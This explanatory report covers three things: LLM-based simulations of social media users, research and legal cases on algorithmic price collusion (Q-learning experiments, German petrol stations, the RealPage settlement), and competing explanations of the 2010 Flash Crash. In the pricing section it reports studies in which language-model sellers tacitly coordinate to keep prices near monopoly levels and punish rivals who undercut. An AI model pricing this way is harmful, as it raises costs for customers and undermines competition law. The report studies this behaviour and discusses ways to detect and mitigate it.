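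A language model given a persona is a poor substitute for a real person. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tested small models on predicting users' comments and strongly advises against giving them only a biography, which led to extremely wordy comments. Giving them records of what the user had written worked better. A language model's training text also contains many accounts of Democrats and Republicans quarrelling online, so a model playing a Republican who follows only Republicans may be reproducing a stereotype that real users fit less closely.

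Researchers can test simulations by comparing them with how people behave. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and three ways of getting them to engage with reliable news. One of these, adding news to the feed, had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human study. Moving news up the feed worked better in the simulation, but that result still needs to be checked against people. D'Ignazi and colleagues went further by measuring how people clicked, using those measurements to predict what a new ranking would do, and testing the prediction on other people. The predicted and actual click patterns agreed closely.

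Even an accurate simulation shows only that a mechanism can produce an outcome. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network became politically divided with or without an engagement ranking, so a divided network on a real platform would not reveal its cause. Researchers need to look for evidence that would differ between the explanations. For instance, if reposting and following are enough to divide a network, real networks with date-ordered feeds should be about as divided as similar networks with engagement rankings. If a bonus for engagement matters, people's reading and sharing should shift when a platform introduces one. Shaw found such a shift in what Facebook users shared after the 2018 update, though that update changed more than the bonus.

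## Pricing programs: petrol stations, rented flats and language-model sellers

Prices are easier to study than political feelings because economists can calculate what independent sellers would charge in a laboratory market, and some governments publish what real sellers charge. Researchers have used both to show that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to, and that petrol margins in Germany rose where neighbouring stations had apparently all adopted pricing programs. It is unclear how common this is elsewhere, and the results for sellers run by language models conflict on several points.

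### Why a high price is usually legal

Price competition works when each seller sets its own price and customers can easily go elsewhere, because a seller who charges far more than its costs then loses business to a cheaper rival. The law protects this competition mainly by forbidding agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit competitors from fixing prices together, directly or through a middleman, but neither stops a seller from independently choosing a high price.

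Sellers can also keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each earn 100 a day when they compete and 150 when both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns 180 a day until its rival responds. Then a price war holds both to 100 a day for three days before they return to the high price. If the rival takes a week to respond, the station gains an extra 210 and loses 150 in the price war, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival responds after one day, the station gains only 30 and still loses 150. Each owner can work this out by watching the other's price board, and both may keep prices high for years without communicating.

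Pricing programs might make collusion easier to sustain, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). One reason is that a seller gains almost nothing by undercutting a rival whose software responds within minutes.

Tacit collusion is hard to forbid directly. A court could hardly order the owner to ignore a price board she sees every morning. If it ordered her to charge the competitive price, someone would have to work out what that price is, which is difficult because high prices can also come from high costs or strong demand. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look instead for communication between competitors, because they cannot inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. In most countries, a company can legally adopt pricing software on its own.

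Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that authorities have also been lenient because they thought people rarely managed to collude without talking. Their experiment tested whether pricing programs could do so.

### How two simple programs learned to keep prices high

In the main version of the experiment, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. Each seller uses its own program, which picks one of 15 prices in every period and then observes both prices and its own profit. The programs know nothing about the customers at the start and cannot communicate.

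Each program uses a method called Q-learning, which amounts to filling in a large table. The rows are the situations it may face, meaning every combination of the two prices charged last time (15 × 15 = 225). The columns are the 15 prices it can charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of what that price is worth in that situation, including later profits. After every period the program revises one cell:

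New estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

Here *α* (0.15 in the main setting) is the weight of new experience, and *δ* (0.95) is the value of profit one period later compared with profit now. Suppose a cell holds 5, the seller earns 0.3, and the best cell in the new situation holds 6. The experience is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15. A price that leads to good situations later can therefore have a high estimate even if it brings little immediate profit.

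The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the prices with the highest estimates. In the main setting, they still choose randomly 37 per cent of the time after 250,000 periods, but about 2 per cent after a million.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated the profit gain:

Profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

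If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 150 and the sellers earn 140, the profit gain is 40/50, or 0.8. The sellers have captured 80 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. A gain of 0 means they earn no more than under competition.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Average profit gains were between 70 and 90 per cent across all settings, and prices usually settled somewhat below the monopoly level.

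High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price earned more. So the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped by about 13 per cent to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both programs then raised their prices, in most cases returning to their starting level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the undercutting seller's total profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

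After a small forced price cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period before raising their prices again. This looks like punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their earlier level would not have fallen further. Programs that could not punish also priced much more competitively. Most of the profit gain disappeared when programs had no memory of past prices or gave far less weight to future profit.

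Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Collusion weakened most when one seller entered and left the market at random. Punishments then became mild, and undercutting was often profitable.

### Learning time and other objections

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years in a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Few markets stay the same for that long. Prices began to rise well before the programs had finished learning, but the gains were modest at first.

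A company could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test this, Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new opponents. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned was useful only against its original opponent. The gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore save a lot of time, but programs trained separately would not collude from the first day.

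Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how they learn. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other conventional learning programs in a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each program competed with every other and with a copy of itself. After ten million periods, prices were close to the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The type of market probably does not explain the difference from Q-learning, because the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues kept a profit gain above 77 per cent even with identical products. A company that buys pricing software rarely knows which learning method it uses, so it may not know whether its program is a kind that colludes.

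### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Clark and Ershov, who belong to the same team, summarise the results in an article of the same name. German petrol stations must report their prices, and the data are public. Trade publications suggest that self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there is no list of the stations that bought it.

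The researchers inferred adoption of the software from four signs: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil costs and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week when a station's behavior changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software caused them.

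Stations that adopted the software may already have differed from those that didn't. For example, an owner whose profits were rising might have had more money to spend on software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across each station's brand to estimate the software's effect. If many stations of one brand adopted, headquarters had probably encouraged or subsidised the software, which gave each station a reason to adopt that had little to do with its local market. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to a little over 9.

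Margins rose much less at stations with no competitor nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted pricing programs than where none had. Where only one of two stations had adopted a program, margins did not rise.

This pattern helps to separate two explanations of how pricing software raises profits. The software may predict demand better and, for example, charge more before a holiday weekend. In that case it should also benefit the only station in a village, or a station whose competitor still sets prices by hand. Alternatively, it may soften competition, in which case it should benefit a station only if a competitor also uses it. The German results fit this second explanation better. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an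 immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Calvano and colleagues' programs had punished undercutting in much the same way.

The study's estimates may be off if the researchers classified some stations wrongly. A brand that promoted the software may have changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, which would affect its stations' margins whether or not they used the software. No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Two programs from one supplier might share data or a pricing rule, while programs from different suppliers would have had to learn to coordinate by themselves. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand acted anticompetitively, and they recommend that authorities take a census of the software in use.

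Publishing petrol prices may have contributed to the problem. It lets drivers find the cheapest petrol, but it also gives every pricing program a complete and almost immediate record of what competitors charge.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices from its first day because it has already learned about price wars in training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested copies of GPT-4 as sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, a model received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

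Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the model's instructions. One added that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other added that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the first, where profits came close to those of a monopolist. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law. In the latest version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

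The models' notes suggest a possible reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The model then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that notes about avoiding a price war can raise prices, but the models rarely mentioned price wars explicitly in their notes, which contained more than 88,000 sentences.

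Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got weaker results. With the profit-focused instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The effect of wording therefore seems robust, but whether both versions lead to high prices depends on the model.

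Some companies already use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that these uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so nobody has yet used market data to study pricing by language models, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol software.

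### What happens when the sellers differ

Most of these experiments use identical sellers. In a real market, one shop may plan for years and another for the current quarter, and they may buy their software from different companies. Keppo and colleagues varied such differences one at a time, using versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to maximise it over a short period.

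| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with good and one with poor data on the rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
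| Five patient models | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has little fear of a future price war, so it is a poor partner for a patient seller. A seller with poor data cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it, so it cannot punish reliably. The figure for three sellers is surprisingly high, but in these markets the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises as more sellers join, which leaves more room for an increase. Percentages for different numbers of sellers are therefore not quite comparable.

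Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether customers are safe as long as competing shops buy from different AI companies, as these results might suggest. The simulated markets had four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as possible. The average profit gain was 0.79 when all four sellers used Claude, 0.72 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. With GPT it was −0.15, but customers did not benefit. The GPT sellers drifted to an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost so many customers that they earned less than under competition.

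Mixing the models had no consistent effect. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than markets where all sellers used either model alone, while markets with one seller of each type reached only 0.02. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones. Lee interprets the individual combinations in some detail, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for testing seven combinations.

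The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when the sellers had different aims, different information or entirely different learning methods. Prices stayed as high as before when the only difference was that one seller used a larger language model than the other. Lee likewise changed only which model each seller used. Two shops with software from different companies may therefore still keep prices high if they have the same aim and can see each other's prices.

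Lee also found that the seller who kept the price up profited less than the sellers who followed it. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. The DeepSeek and Claude sellers charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. A regulator who went after the price leader would therefore be penalizing the company that gained less.

Researchers disagree more sharply about what sellers should know about each other. When Bichler and colleagues gave language models a full record of past prices, including the rival's, prices stayed high even though the products were identical. When models received only a summary of their own results, prices moved towards the competitive level. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects, but each test had only five runs and the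 runs varied widely. Nearly all of the models' notes discussed the rival when they had the full record, but almost none did when they had the summary and no rival prices.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) proves nearly the opposite mathematically. In its model, sellers who take competitors' prices into account earn more than those who ignore them, and prices become competitive if every seller takes them into account. If all sellers ignore each other's prices and experiment too little, prices can get stuck at almost any level, including a high one.

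The two results can both be right, because the sellers use the information differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers use competitors' prices to estimate demand and then charge whatever earns most in the next period. They never avoid a price cut because of how competitors might react. Bichler and colleagues' language models often do, at least according to the models' notes. Knowing competitors' prices helps a seller compete if it considers only the next period, and collude if it plans further ahead. A ban on tracking competitors could therefore help or harm customers, depending on which kind of program is common.

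The first company to adopt a language model may lower prices. In another of Bichler and colleagues' tests, language models that saw only summaries of their own results competed against slower conventional programs and earned about 71 per cent of the joint profit, mainly by undercutting them. A study of early adopters could therefore find lower prices but miss what happens once every company has switched, just as an experiment on a few thousand feeds misses how politicians would adapt.

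### RealPage and its landlords

The German stations may have coordinated without a common supplier. Many American landlords, however, used software from the same company, RealPage, which recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and extended the case to several large landlords in January 2025. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage non-public data, such as the rents tenants had agreed to, lease terms and how many flats were empty, and RealPage used the combined data to recommend rents to all of them.

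Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke cartel if the competitors (the spokes) have agreed to coordinate through a common partner (the hub). In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) explains why a pricing company would make an unusually good hub. Its program can adjust the collusive price to each flat and each week, whereas a manufacturer can suggest one retail price for everyone. The company receives its customers' actual prices, so it would notice at once if one of them charged less. It can also threaten to cut off a customer who ignores its recommendations.

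RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. It also had a serious argument that its service improved efficiency, because a specialist with data from many buildings can predict demand better than one landlord can. A program that detects falling demand early may recommend a lower rent and so help fill flats that would otherwise stay empty. Landlords would have a good reason to pay for that even if none of their competitors did.

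Harrington accepts this argument but adds a complication. Suppose better predictions are worth 5 per cent of a landlord's profit. A landlord who drops the program to undercut the others loses that 5 per cent, so he will keep it unless undercutting earns him more. If the predictions were worth only 1 per cent, he would drop it much sooner. Proof that the software is useful therefore does not show that it is harmless, because a more useful program can push rents further above the competitive level before landlords stop using it.

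Evidence on rents partly supports both sides. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in buildings with rent-setting software rose more than others when the market was strong and fell more when it was weak, as they should if the software improves prediction. But the overall pattern of rents fitted coordination among the software's users better than independent pricing, and they estimated that this coordination cost tenants about 25 dollars a month per flat. The estimate depends on a model of what landlords would have charged independently. Harrington cites the paper as evidence of rents above the competitive level.

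Proving an illegal agreement is harder still. In cases about other pricing programs, lawyers for renters and customers have argued that no company would hand over confidential data unless it knew that its competitors were doing the same. Harrington considers this argument weak, because a company can benefit from better pricing whatever its competitors do, and companies can hardly work out each other's data from the recommendations they receive. A pricing company is also paid to keep discussing its customers' prices with them, which would normally look suspicious from a supplier. By early 2026, the private lawsuits over flats had survived the first attempts to dismiss them, while similar cases about hotel rooms were going badly for the customers.

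The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but accepted these conditions:

- The program may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train the program on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and the program may not use them to estimate differences between areas smaller than a state.
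- RealPage must remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or brought competing users' rents into line.
- It must stop collecting confidential information through market surveys and stop discussing such information at its meetings with landlords.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks compliance, and RealPage must cooperate in the case against the landlords.

A settlement of this kind needs a judge's approval after a period for public comment. The restrictions make coordination harder, but the program can still use publicly advertised rents. If Bichler and colleagues' results carry over to flats, the advertised rents of nearby buildings would still provide part of the information needed for coordination. They are less exact than the rents in signed leases, though, because they leave out private discounts.

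### Harrington's test

In an earlier paper, Harrington proposed looking for an agreement in price data by comparing markets, or periods, in which different shares of competitors use the same program. If the program's users have an agreement, their prices should rise with that share; otherwise, their average price should stay about the same.

A program that maximises the joint profit of its users will choose higher rents as those users own more of the town's flats. Suppose a rent increase drives ten tenants out of one landlord's building. A landlord who considers only his own profit counts all ten as lost, whoever else uses the program. But if the program's users own 20 per cent of the other flats in town, about two of the ten will move into one of those flats, and the group loses only about eight. If they own 60 per cent, the group loses only about four. Because a larger group loses fewer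 tenants when one of its landlords raises the rent, it can profit from a larger increase.

Researchers can often apply the test to public data before a case goes to trial, and Harrington thinks a positive result could help a lawsuit survive an early motion to dismiss. Once a court gives them access to the program, they can also feed it different adoption rates and see whether its recommendations change. Market data are harder to interpret because landlords may adopt software mainly in cities where rents are rising anyway.

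A positive result can show that a program treats its users as a group, but not that the landlords knew of this or agreed to it. Harrington lists the possibility that the pricing company causes the harm without its customers' approval or knowledge. A court may still need emails, sales presentations or testimony to establish that the landlords agreed.

The German petrol results resemble the pattern in Harrington's test, since margins rose most where all the stations had adopted pricing programs. But Harrington assumes a common program, and the German stations may have used several. Independent programs that learn to punish undercutting could produce the same pattern, because they too work only when rivals use similar programs. The pattern is therefore good evidence that competition weakened, but it does little to show that there was an agreement.

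### Who could change the outcome

RealPage wrote the program and received the landlords' data, so it could have stopped combining the data at any time. A landlord who stopped using the program would have protected only his own tenants, because it would still have recommended rents to the other landlords. The settlement was possible because the authorities knew that RealPage could change the system on its own. This was true whatever a court might have decided about an illegal agreement.

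Independent programs offer no such point. In German towns with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted a pricing program, so either owner could probably have undone the increase by going back to setting prices by hand. But that would have reduced her profit, and she may not have known there was an increase to undo. According to the software companies, most stations let the program run without intervention. An owner would see only that business had improved, and a regulator would not know which stations to ask.

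Authorities could instead regulate how the programs behave. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts order companies to hand over their programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which is impossible with a human manager. Clark and Ershov discuss testing programs before companies use them and flagging those that punish price cuts. But a program that matches a competitor's lower price may simply be competing, so a test would have to distinguish price cuts meant to win customers from those meant to discourage the competitor from cutting again. It could perhaps check whether the program goes lower than it needs to and raises its price again as soon as the competitor does.

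Language models would be harder to test, because a small change in their instructions or in the data they see can change the result. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the sellers for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor worked best. Calvano and colleagues also found that random entry disrupted collusion more than anything else they tried. So even if a regulator cannot find anyone to order to stop, making it easier to open new petrol stations might help.

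If many sellers rely on one language model, its developer would be somewhere between the hub of a collusive scheme and an outsider. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers who delegate pricing to the same model and shows how the model's built-in tendencies can facilitate collusion. The developer could change those tendencies for all sellers at once, but it may not know that its customers compete, and unlike RealPage, it did not design its product to set prices.

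New laws deal mainly with shared programs. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts software that coordinates rents among landlords. Since January 2026, California has banned companies from using a common pricing program as part of a conspiracy and from coercing others into following such a program's recommendations. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested broader changes in case evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged. Companies accused of illegal conduct might then have to prove that their program had not contributed to it, and suppliers of pricing software could become liable. Neither American law would clearly cover two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned, without contact between the owners, that undercutting the other was unprofitable.

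## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped by about 1,000 points, and people soon called the episode the Flash Crash. Investigators had records of nearly every order and trade, far more data than outsiders have about Facebook's feeds or German petrol stations. But they still disagreed about whether to blame a mutual fund company, high-frequency traders or a man trading from London. Exchanges meanwhile adopted trading pauses and price limits that work regardless of who starts a crash.

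### The contract at the centre of the crash

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A futures contract commits two parties to trade later at a price they agree on now. The E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The parties settle it in cash, so no shares change hands. One contract was worth 50 dollars times the index, or about 55,000 dollars that day. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if share prices fall, a gain on the contracts offsets some of the loss.

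Offers to buy and sell wait in the exchange's order book until somebody accepts them. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 100 contracts at 1,100 and another 100 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 150 contracts gets 1,100 for the first 100 but only 1,099.75 for the last 50. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. That requires plenty of waiting offers, or traders who quickly add new ones.

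High-frequency traders use programs to buy and sell many times a minute, and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs buy in one market and sell nearly the same thing at a higher price in another. Their trades normally keep prices in the two markets close together, but also spread a fall in one market to the other.

Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, recalled in *Crash Cart* (2010) that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

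### From 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. The table combines their account with price movements from a later CFTC court filing. All times are New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars |
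| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by 3 per cent, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated |
| 2:45 | The E-mini falls by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buying orders remain, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
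| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are almost back to their earlier prices |

An automatic safeguard triggered the pause. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another sale. The exchange's computer halts trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, traders can still add, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a single reopening price. Programs have ample time to send new orders in five seconds, though people have little time to think.

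A separate crisis in individual shares continued after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from 39.98 dollars at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at 39.51 dollars by 2:50. Trades at one cent were possible because some dealers had left placeholder offers to buy that they never expected to be accepted. Once the serious offers had gone, stop orders from small investors reached these placeholders. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from earlier ones, but an investor who had sold a 40-dollar share for 20 dollars bore the loss.

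### A program that sold faster as trading grew

The mutual fund company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or how long the sale should last. Volume measures how often contracts change hands, not how many people want to keep them, so a seller following this seemingly cautious rule could still disturb a busy market.

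When the program began, high-frequency traders were among its likely buyers, and at one point they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut this position by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000, over a third of the market's volume. Most of this buying and selling cancelled out. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, the agency's economists named it "hot potato volume" because traders were passing the same positions back and forth within seconds.

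A simple model shows how this could speed up the program. Suppose others trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in that minute, including the original sale.

Volume this minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × *m* × volume last minute

If the first buyer keeps every contract (*m* = 1), volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 1,000 of them. If each contract changes hands 5 times, volume settles at about 18,000 a minute and the program sells about 1,600. If each changes hands 10 times, volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. At 12 times or more, volume has no stable level, and both volume and the program's sales keep growing until buyers run out. The number of people willing to hold the contracts is the same in every case.

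The staff found that the real program responded to rising volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The economist Donald Marron called this a positive feedback loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). In an earlier large sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes.

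### Was it the mutual fund company?

News organisations identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas-based company. The argument for blaming it is based on the size, speed and timing of the sale. No other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day that year, and the steepest fall began nine minutes after its selling program started.

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports the company's reply that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis at the time and that the market normally absorbs sales of this size. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, firms like it may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. That is unlikely to be true of trades this large, because the staff found only two others of equal or greater size in the previous 12 months. The company's own earlier sale shows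 that the market could absorb 75,000 contracts, but those contracts were sold much more slowly.

The recovery is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the accusation. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Its heavy selling was therefore not enough to push the price down when buyers were willing to return.

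Researchers also disagree about how forcefully the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never accepted buyers' existing offers, but only posted its own and waited for buyers to accept them. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from the seller, found that half the program's orders were the kind that trade immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen proposed another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Americans trade the same shares on many exchanges, and prices on these exchanges diverged just before the crash. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. If arbitrageurs had stopped trading between markets, the seller could reach only the buyers in Chicago, even if others were waiting elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence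 "suggestive", and the arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were already moving unusually.

### Was it the high-frequency traders?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They picked out, from more than 15,000 accounts, those that traded regularly but kept their holdings small both during the day and at its end. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

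High-frequency traders' combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying. High-frequency traders were not going to hold that many, although they traded far more than that every few minutes. Opportunistic traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess.

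Kirilenko and colleagues also compared high-frequency traders' purchases and sales with price changes, second by second. These traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and they continued to do so during the crash, while ordinary market makers, who usually buy when others are selling, changed their trading pattern.

In a May 2011 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the summary of the published version, they say only that these traders' trading pattern stayed the same. The two findings are compatible because selling quickly when prices slip does little damage on a day with many buyers but a lot when buyers are scarce. But their consistent behavior is also weak evidence of guilt, since these traders had no duty to keep buying in this market.

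This study does not independently confirm the official account. Its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff based part of the official account on an early version of the study.

### Was it Navinder Sarao?

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was his company's only employee. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2015), he had asked a software company to adapt an ordinary trading program so that it placed four to six very large selling orders a few price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and might lower their own prices, and Sarao could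 then profit from the movement.

On 6 May Sarao's program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40. It displayed up to 3,600 contracts for sale, between 20 and 29 per cent of all visible selling orders, and replaced or changed them more than 19,000 times. By the end, these orders were almost as large as all the buying orders combined. The price fell by 3.6 per cent during that time, and the CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the conditions behind the fall.

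Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a related civil case, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash, and a court ordered him to pay more than 38 million dollars, as the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The admissions establish that he manipulated prices, but not that his actions were necessary for the crash.

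The timing of Sarao's orders and his trading record both count against that stronger claim. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began, although he kept placing and cancelling other large orders by hand until 2:45. He also used the program on at least 442 trading days, only one of which is known for a crash. Two days before the crash, he switched it on 31 times and was the fifth-largest trader in the market.

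Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested whether orders so far from the current price affect what happens next. They found little or no relationship, and where they found one, the effect was minuscule. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and argue that even if he did, he could not have foreseen it. But they concede that some trading programs may have been watching for imbalances deep in the order book. If those programs drove other traders away, nobody could prove it now.

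### Why the records did not settle the argument

The but-for test requires knowing what other people would have done without Waddell & Reed or without Sarao, and trading records show only what they did. A researcher would have to rerun the afternoon with one or the other removed. Nobody outside the firms had the programs that would have responded, and nobody can rerun the decisions of the people who switched their programs off.

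Researchers also used records with different gaps. Kirilenko and colleagues could tell which account made each trade but did not see unfilled orders, which are the ones that matter in a spoofing case. Aldrich and colleagues had all the orders near the current price, timed to the millisecond, but did not know who had placed them.

Researchers compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when traders sent the Chicago exchange more messages than on any earlier day. The price followed a similar path through the same hour but did not suddenly collapse. So a nervous market and a flood of messages are not enough to cause a crash. The researchers' simulation suggests that the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower traders who care what the shares are worth. The simulation fits the data, but other models might fit it too.

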